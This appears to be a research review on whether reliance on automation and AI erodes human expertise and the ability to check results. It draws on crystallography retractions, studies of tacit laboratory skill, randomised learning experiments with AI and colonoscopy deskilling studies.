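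Each spot in an X-ray pattern has a partner on the opposite side. The two are normally equally bright, but heavy atoms in the crystal make them differ slightly, and crystallographers use that difference to work out the phases. The program swapped the partners, so a difference of +3 became −3. The group's other software, which located the heavy atoms, could produce either their true arrangement or its mirror image. The mirror image gives a nonsensical map when the data are correct, but with the differences reversed it gives a plausible map in which every phase has the wrong sign. In the formula above, replacing φ with −φ turns ρ(x) into ρ(−x), which inverts the whole map without changing the strength of any wave.

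In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) tested how visible this error would be. He took data from two proteins with known structures, reversed the sign and ran standard software. The quality statistics were almost indistinguishable from those for the correct data, because they depended on the size of the differences and not on their sign. A sharp map would still have exposed the mistake, because the proteins' helices (spirals) would have turned the wrong way. At the resolution of the 2001 paper, it was very difficult to see which way they turned.

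Another warning was the group's suspiciously high free R factor, which measures how badly a model predicts data held back during fitting. The group attributed the high score to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered the score but made overfitting worse. They had also discarded weak data, which improved the apparent fit. Jeffrey concluded that getting the score into a publishable range seemed to have mattered more than carefully comparing the model with the map.

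Some specialists had doubts from the start, because biochemical experiments pointed to a different shape. Christopher Higgins, who worked on the same family of proteins, told Gawrylewski (*Retractions unsettle structural bio*) that his team "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher provided the proof by publishing a much clearer structure of a related protein. Separate work by Tate exposed the problem with EmrE. By the time of the retractions, the five papers had received about 729 citations.

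Some people had the knowledge to question the structures and used it, so this doesn't look like deskilling. Chang told Gawrylewski that he hadn't questioned the program's output at the time, which is closer to automation bias. Higgins's experience also shows that expertise may be enough to raise suspicion but not to settle the matter, which in this case took five years and a new experiment. A reference test, running the program on data from a protein of known structure, could have exposed the swap much sooner. As a similar safeguard, Jeffrey recommends using widely shared and well-tested software.

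The five papers were also not independent. The same program processed the data for both proteins, and Jeffrey found that the earlier MsbA structures had influenced how the group interpreted its later maps.

### What the Protein Data Bank's reports changed

The Protein Data Bank, the world's archive of protein structures, has required the underlying data for new X-ray structures since 2008, so that others can test each model against its data. It also asked panels of experts to choose the checks it now runs on every structure. The resulting reports rank each structure against the rest of the archive on sliding scales from red to blue, so a biologist can compare two structures without knowing what each test measures (Smart, Horský and colleagues, 2018, *Worldwide Protein Data Bank validation information*).

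Protein models have improved on some measures but not on others. Smart and colleagues found that implausible shapes, such as atoms too close together, had become steadily rarer. But in a typical model, the share of the protein's building blocks that fitted the experimental map poorly rose from under 2% before 1997 to about 4% in 2007, then fell to about 3%. Researchers may have been attempting harder structures, so the rise doesn't show that they became less careful. It is also unclear how much of the later improvement came from the reports, since some of it continued an earlier trend.

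Smart and colleagues warn that the reports may also lead researchers to aim for a clean report instead of an accurate model. For example, deleting the parts of a protein that the software flags improves most of the scores without improving the model. A user who relies only on the coloured scales may not notice.

### How far these precedents apply to AI

Neither field collapsed when its practitioners stopped doing the work by hand, which counts against the strongest version of the validator's dilemma. Crystallography in particular suggests that a field can rely on many users with little training if a few experts build good checks and someone reads the results. In the 2020s, crystallographers still had enough skill to re-examine the diffraction data from the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory.

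But these tools did much less than an AI agent does. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, points out that scientists wrote all the rules in earlier systems of this kind. Jeannot's *The Industrialization of Research* distinguishes AI that solves a problem people have defined from AI that reformulates the problem itself. The Chang case shows that even a simple, predictable program can mislead experts for years. But people handled each later stage, from reading the map to fitting the model, and Jeffrey thought they should have caught the error when they read the map. An agent that carried out every stage would remove those chances for people to catch errors unless someone deliberately restored them.

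Crystallography is also unusually easy to check. Atoms have known sizes, bonds have typical lengths, and by 2009 chemists could compare a new small molecule with nearly 500,000 others. An economist studying a job-training programme has no comparable check, because no law of nature fixes how much employment should rise.

The historical record is probably too favourable as well. Powell and Spek helped build the systems they described, and both wrote when their fields still had enough experts to find mistakes. A field that had lost the ability to find mistakes would publish few retractions and might look healthy.

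Crystallographers also had decades to adapt, whereas Anthropic's figures suggest that people can hand much of their research to AI within months. Even with that time, crystallographers had to keep working on the checks. In 2009, Spek noted that some tests were for detectors that laboratories had largely replaced, and that the newer detectors needed their own tests. The number of tests has since grown from about 400 to 572, according to *A survey of crystallographic quality metrics from CIFs*, so the field has kept at least a few people who know what to test for.

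## Field studies of hands-on laboratory knowledge

Crystallographers could turn many of their checks into software because they could describe what a good structure looks like. Laboratory skill is often harder to put into words, and since the 1970s sociologists have studied how it passes from one laboratory to another. Most of their findings concern getting an experiment to work, so they are more useful for understanding how research is done than how it is checked.

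### The TEA laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. It worked at ordinary air pressure, where an electric discharge tends to collapse into a spark instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The equipment was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

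In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, sent a member of staff there, or received one from it.

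In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a laser's circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't show how long the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long. Its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, would then stop the laser from working. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

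The experts didn't always know what mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. But a third built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and a fourth built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Some of the missing knowledge was kept secret because laboratories were competing. One physicist told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". So the failure of written instructions doesn't prove that better ones were impossible. Collins also acknowledged that this field probably suited his argument unusually well, because it was too new for anyone to have learned the relevant skills as a student.

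The most important finding for doctoral training is that every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. If this pattern is typical, supervisors who have only read reports of AI-run experiments will struggle to teach students to do such experiments themselves.

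Checking a laser was much easier than building one, because it either worked or it didn't. A failure was harder to interpret. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up without finding out why.

### The Q of sapphire

Telling success from failure is harder when the result is a number that nobody knows in advance. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists at Glasgow University who were trying to reproduce a Russian measurement. The quality factor, Q, describes how slowly an object stops ringing after something sets it vibrating. Physicists wanted mirrors with a high Q for gravitational-wave detectors, and sapphire looked promising. If a crystal rings at frequency f, the time its vibration takes to fall to half its original size is:

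t = (ln 2 / π) × Q / f ≈ 0.22 × Q / f

The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times per second. With a Q of 400 million, the vibration takes about 37 minutes to halve, compared with less than two minutes for a Q of 20 million.

A group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for about 20 years. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian results.

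The difficulty is that the crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and energy escapes through the thread and its clamp as well as inside the crystal. The losses add up:

1 / measured Q = 1 / crystal's Q + 1 / Q from other losses

Suppose the crystal's own Q is 400 million, but the thread and clamp drain 19 times as much energy as the crystal does. The measured Q is then 400 million divided by 20, or 20 million. If the physicist repeats the run with the same thread and clamp, she gets about the same number again. This doesn't confirm the crystal's Q, because most of the energy loss in both runs comes from the thread and clamp.

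The Glasgow physicists were experienced experimenters, but without experience of this particular measurement they could easily have taken a bad run for a good one. Their leader told Collins that when several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they used to be tempted to accept it. A visiting Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, would go on making tiny changes for days before he believed a value. The Glasgow team said that, most of all, they learned "patience" from him.

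The Glasgow team took about a year to learn to measure a high Q. In 1998 they spent a week in Moscow, and Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high Q. The team spent another three weeks on a crystal Checkhov had left behind, tried 20 ways of hanging it, and measured a Q no higher than about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal wasn't as good as he had said. They still trusted him, because while working beside them he had correctly warned that certain changes would make the reading worse. In June 1999, after another week together, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

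The Russian result broke no law of physics, although Checkhov's reply might have sounded like an excuse to an outsider. Collins remarks that a similar sequence of events would almost disprove a claim about the paranormal. Few experimental faults can make Q look too high, though stray losses can easily make it look too low. Someone who has never hung a crystal can follow that argument from the equation, so some of the checking required only a knowledge of physics.

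Much of what the visitors learned was also possible to write down once someone had noticed it. Collins describes five kinds of knowledge that people pick up through contact:

- tricks that people conceal, or that journals have no room for
- details that one person doesn't realise the other needs
- things that people can show but not describe
- habits whose importance neither person has noticed
- abilities such as speaking grammatically, which people have without knowing how they do it

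He thought the last kind played no part in what passed between Moscow and Glasgow. The Glasgow team had been using long threads. Checkhov used very short ones, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. A Russian book already contained a drawing with a short thread, but readers could easily have taken it for a rough sketch. The same book recommended fat where the thread touched the crystal, but there was no exact way to say how much. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across his nose or behind his ear to grease it. The Glasgow team copied the ear method and found that some people's skin was too dry for it to work.

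An Australian group briefly reported reproducing the Russian results independently, so contact with Moscow may not have been essential. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* also cites a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model, trained on chemists' unpublished failed experiments, was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. Some knowledge that looks tacit may therefore just be unrecorded, and an AI system could learn it if laboratories kept better records.

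### Weapons design after testing stopped

If skill passes mainly from person to person, it could disappear when people stop practising it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to make this case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". Anyone who started again would have to reinvent part of the skill rather than simply copy earlier work. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

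After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, weapons designers came to depend more on computer simulation. A Los Alamos designer quoted in The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* feared that younger colleagues were good at using the simulation codes but "know the guts a lot less than they should". The older designers had all written a code from scratch, while the younger ones had modified someone else's. But this fear is one senior designer's impression, and it doesn't show that the younger designers' judgement was worse.

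It would be hard to find out. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that designers at the Livermore laboratory were very confident in the weapons because experiments agreed with simulations and the designers agreed with one another. But if they all learned from the same codes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and they can no longer check it with a full test. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is plausible, but the later accounts neither confirm nor refute it.

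### Whether a language model can supply the skill

Collins's physicists had to find someone who already knew how to do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help instead. They were mainly concerned that models might help novices acquire dangerous skills, but their trial is also a rare controlled test of how people learn practical laboratory work.

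One study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

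The researchers had designed the trial for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real benefit. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest harm to a large benefit. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

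The trial also gives some evidence against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected that keeping cells alive would be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet-only group and 69% of the group with models succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Video can show things that are hard to describe, so it may replace some of the visits that laser builders needed in 1971.

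Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may have been unable to recognise wrong answers. In one task, the models often gave incorrect advice. Participants who used them requested materials sooner than the other group but were about as likely to request the right ones. This is consistent with poor checking, but the trial didn't measure whether participants could spot errors. It also doesn't show how well an experienced scientist would have used the same advice.

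### Judging an experiment without being able to run it

Someone who has never run an experiment can more easily tell a good run from a bad one when success is visible. Anyone can see whether a laser works. But a low Q (quality factor) measured in sapphire could mean poor sapphire or poor technique, and researchers needed practice or an experienced colleague to tell which. A student reproducing a known result has an easier job because she knows what answer to expect.

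Full practical skill isn't always enough to settle whether an experiment was done properly. Scientists usually judge this by whether the result falls in the right range. If they disagree about what the right result is, they need good experiments to find it, but they can't use the result to decide which experiments are good. Collins calls this problem the "experimenters' regress", and it can leave skilled people arguing indefinitely.

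Collins later argued that people can also learn to judge work they can't do. He spent many years among gravitational-wave physicists and could discuss their research in detail, although he couldn't have done it himself. With his colleague Robert Evans, he distinguished "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work, from "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about it competently and make sound technical judgements. People acquire the second kind through long conversation with practitioners. In a small test in 2006, gravitational-wave physicists compared Collins's written answers to technical questions with a physicist's and couldn't reliably tell which were his.

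This counts against a simple version of the validator's dilemma, in which only people who have done the work can check it. Scientific managers and referees regularly judge methods they have never used. The economics student might also learn to question a regression by spending years discussing regressions with economists, even if she wrote little code herself.

But someone who can sound like a physicist on paper may still be unable to spot a faulty run. In Glasgow, Collins watched a physicist look at the ring of grease on a crystal and judge that there wasn't quite enough, which would explain a slightly low Q. The physicist said this judgment came from having done the experiment before, and Collins probably couldn't have learned to make it from conversation alone.

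Interactional expertise also depends on having practitioners to talk to. If nobody in a field did the work by hand any more, newcomers would have no one to learn it from.

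## Controlled experiments on learning with AI help

Researchers can test for never-skilling directly by randomly assigning people to learn something with or without AI, then taking the AI away and comparing what the two groups can do. Because the assignment is random, any difference probably comes from the AI and not from the kind of person who chooses to use it. Participants so far have mostly been pupils, undergraduates, programmers and lawyers, so the results apply to scientists only by analogy.

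### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

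The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen through a fellowship. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the 17-point gap between those averages may be a slight overstatement. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about diagnosing errors in code. This result matters more for validation than the overall score. Someone checking AI-written code can look up the syntax, but has to notice when the code is wrong and work out why.

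Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI got better at this because they made more mistakes. The typical participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of those errors involved Trio's central ideas. For example, Python gives a warning when a program sets up an operation but never waits for it to run. Someone who has fixed that problem can recognize it. For most of the AI group, the code worked the first time, so they had little to fix.

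But the evidence for this is thin. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, and the quiz had only 14 questions. A question about a bug may also reveal that there is a bug to find, whereas someone checking a finished analysis gets no such hint.

Scores within the AI group varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of them into six patterns:

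| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% |

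The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Those who left the debugging to the AI did worst and took the longest. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. Groups of two to seven people are also too small to compare reliably.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. They were more like postdoctoral researchers learning a new statistics package than students learning statistics. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the result doesn't show what either group would have remembered a month later. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents that do the whole job, but they didn't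 test this.

### Answers and hints in school mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of AI help in a much larger experiment, with nearly 1,000 pupils. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the pupils came from about fifty classes at a Turkish high school and had four 90-minute sessions. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and the rest without AI.

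Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. Pupils with the tutor did 127% better on the practice problems. On the test, they only matched the pupils who had practised without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. The tutor's restrictions therefore prevented most of the harm but didn't help pupils learn more.

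A teacher who saw only the practice work would have badly misjudged what the pupils had learned. A doctoral supervisor who judges a student by her AI-assisted analyses could make the same mistake. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the pupils who used AI, including the high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning.

Even 15 minutes of AI help can worsen people's performance once the help is removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems to solve online, with or without GPT-5, and removed the AI without warning for the last three. In their first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for the control group.

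But that comparison was unfair, because Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. When a second experiment screened everyone beforehand without AI, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, but in the second this could have been chance.

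In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern among programmers, and both results have the same weakness. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, points out that researchers assign people to a tool, not to a way of thinking. Copying answers plausibly causes the harm, but people who copy may also have already been less interested in learning.

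The same review describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and a gain of that size would take an average person past about 84% of the others. Participants still did the task themselves, so the AI's feedback did not replace their practice.

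### Patent lawyers reviewing drafts

Patent drafting is closer to research than doing fractions is, because the lawyer must understand a new invention and describe it precisely. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) ran a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, reported in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* At the end, they also asked the lawyers to review a patent application without AI, a task close to validation.

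According to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, AI improved the quality of patent drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The lawyers who scored the drafts didn't know which ones had involved AI. In the review done without AI, experienced lawyers who had been using AI did better than those who hadn't. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience showed no average gain, and their scores were more spread out.

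Taken at face value, the average gain of zero means that junior lawyers who spent three months with AI could review a draft about as well as those who spent three months without it, which counts against never-skilling. But *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the experiment, reports that only 24 juniors did the unaided review, 7 of them in the control group. In a simple comparison of 17 people with 7, the standard error is about 0.45 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of nearly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, which is larger than the effect in Shen and Tamkin's study.

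The result for experienced lawyers is firmer, at 0.45 standard deviations. Perhaps they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were good and so learned from them. If so, AI helps people get better at checking once they have some expertise, which wouldn't help a first-year student. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor told Lichtenberg (2026) that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence".

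Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the experiment, and the results could be misleading if different kinds of people dropped out of each group. Google paid for the study, supplied the tool and employed six of the seven authors. The firms had also done patent work for Google.

### Experiments that found no harm

Several other experiments found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision. Those with ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A week later, they still had the advantage and also wrote better unaided essays.

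In an earlier version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes attribute part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. This supports the reply that people use the effort AI saves for something more valuable. But the students were learning facts and concepts, which can be learned well by reading. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were learning to make something work, which probably depends more on making mistakes.

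An experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke supports the same conclusion. They gave 334 university students a textbook to prepare for an economics exam, and some of the students also had a GPT-4 tutor. According to 190researchblog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, the tutor improved learning even when access was unrestricted. But *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found no overall effect in a similar experiment with 572 students.

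Law students also did better after using AI, although it is less clear that they had learned more. National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* describes a trial with about 100 students at the University of Minnesota. Some used AI to summarise legal materials, and then everyone applied those materials to a client's problem without AI. The AI users did better on this second task, though the researchers had thought they might do worse. The researchers attribute the result to the better summaries these students had to work from, which would not mean the students were better at legal reasoning.

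In the last part of the trial, all the students used AI to revise their own memos. Weak memos improved, but students with strong memos often made them worse. Automation bias could explain why these students accepted bad changes. A lack of skill probably doesn't, because they had reasoned well on their own.

### Effects over months and years

Few experiments have followed people for long enough to resemble scientific training. The longest study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* by Strömberg, Lei and Wu, is not randomised. It uses 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils who began using AI at different times. After pupils started, their homework scores rose by 18% and their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%.

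Strömberg and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as in the job-training example. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that they compared AI users with pupils who hadn't yet started using it, which avoids that example's faulty baseline. But a pupil may start using AI because she is losing interest in school, and her marks might have fallen without it. The study also relied on pupils' own reports of when they started.

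The full drop in scores on high-school and college entrance exams took about two years to appear. If AI caused it, an experiment lasting an hour or even three months could miss much of the harm. Pupils who used AI did just as well in exams as non-users if they spent as long on their homework, so the losses weren't inevitable.

Gross and colleagues cite the studies of Turkish pupils, Chinese pupils and patent lawyers when they warn that AI could put scientific expertise at risk. The studies make that concern reasonable, but a doctorate differs from school homework in ways that could matter. A doctoral student works on one problem for years, and a supervisor can question her about it. She may later fill the gaps in her understanding that AI left in her first year, or she may build further work on them. The evidence also leaves out bench skill, because the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong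 and colleagues measured whether novices could complete tasks with AI, not what they could do afterwards without it.

### From a test score to a missed error

A lower quiz score doesn't necessarily mean someone will miss more errors in real work, where they have more time and can look things up. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) argues that a proper test of checking skill should come after a delay, use new material and specify which resources people may use.

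The comparison group also matters, because, as Trattner points out, practising with AI can be worse than practising by hand and still better than not practising at all. If the student would otherwise have spent a month working through staggered adoption by hand, using AI may leave her understanding it less well. But if she would never have studied the method otherwise, even studying it superficially with AI could make her a better checker.

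Trattner discusses a four-week study by Rani and colleagues that came closer to testing this, because its participants judged whether claims were true. They did better while using AI, but their accuracy on new claims immediately afterward declined over the four weeks. The study had no group without AI, so boredom could also explain the decline. Karny and colleagues found no loss of skill after people used AI in a different task that involved making a series of decisions.

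*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) outlines a study that could settle more of this. Teams doing a recurring task would receive an AI checking tool in random order, and researchers would plant errors to measure how many of them people catch on their own. Some teams would also get extra training, to test whether it can replace the lost practice.

Running such a study on doctoral students would be hard, partly because the control group would have to avoid AI for years. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, about 25% still used it after an explicit warning.

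## Studies of experienced workers after automation

Experiments on learners mostly involve people who are new to a subject, so they offer little evidence about whether experts lose skills they already have. To find out, researchers need to test experienced people without a machine after they have got used to working with one. Researchers have done this with doctors and accountants, but the studies covered here don't include research scientists.

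### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The procedure is unusually easy to study because doctors track their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

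In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

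Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, in examinations without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four clinics, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

A before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

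detection rate = share of patients with an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

A drop in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% could mean that doctors got worse at finding adenomas or that fewer patients had them. If 35.5% of the earlier patients had an adenoma and doctors found one in 80% of those patients, the detection rate would be 28.4%. It would then drop to 22.4% if the doctors' success rate fell to 63%, or if their success rate stayed at 80% but only 28% of the later patients had an adenoma. The adenoma and success rates in this example are invented, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed.

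The mix of patients probably did change. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical review of the study, Zhou (2025) thinks some differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment.

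The doctors were also busier. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that fatigue or shorter examinations could have lowered the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

The examinations done with AI add to the doubt. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, less than they had found without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. A change in patients would easily explain this, because it would lower the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had come to depend on the AI and did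 worse whenever it was off. If they are right, the randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their comparison groups may have been dependent on it too.

Much of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 percentage points instead of 6. Some of their earlier success may have been luck, in which case their rate would have fallen anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise this effect, called regression to the mean, to explain why rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, but it doesn't easily explain why rates fell at all four clinics.

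### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the whole drop, lack of practice probably doesn't explain it. The doctors did 648 examinations without AI in the later period, compared with 795 before, so they were still practising almost as much. People with decades of experience would be unlikely to lose a skill in three months while using it on about half their examinations.

Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking growths. Someone who has learned to wait for the marker might keep doing so when it is off. But Troya and colleagues measured eye movements while people were using AI, so their experiment doesn't show that the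 habit persists.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, call the change "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors with AI may spend less effort watching every frame and more on making sure the camera sees the whole bowel surface. That could be a sensible trade as long as the AI is working. The Polish figures don't show that it paid off, since detection with AI was no better than before.

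The difference between lost skill and changed habits matters for the validator's dilemma because a doctor who has stopped looking carefully may not need retraining. Showing her the figures may be enough. The Polish data are also somewhat reassuring about the most serious growths. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the AI arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062), although these were too rare for the study to rule out a modest change.

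In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### The Norwegian trial

Mori also worked on a larger trial that followed doctors after they stopped using AI, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six of the doctors were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

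The trial's indicator was the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure used by Norway's national endoscopy registry. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and some are adenomas. The doctor estimates the size during the examination, so the registry doesn't have to wait for a laboratory result.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
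| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group got significantly worse after losing the AI. Three of the experienced doctors did better at the end than at the start, and three did worse.

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but they don't seem to have learned from it. Their rate rose from 31.9% at the start to 36.3% in the last phase, mostly because the three of the seven doctors who had started with the lowest rates did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in that phase. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group would still have scored about 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which takes account of who did each examination, also shows almost no change. Most of the benefit disappeared once the AI was off, much as it did for the school pupils who practised mathematics with a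 chatbot.

The result for the experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. A fall as large as the 6 points found in Poland is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The Polish estimate is also uncertain, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other.

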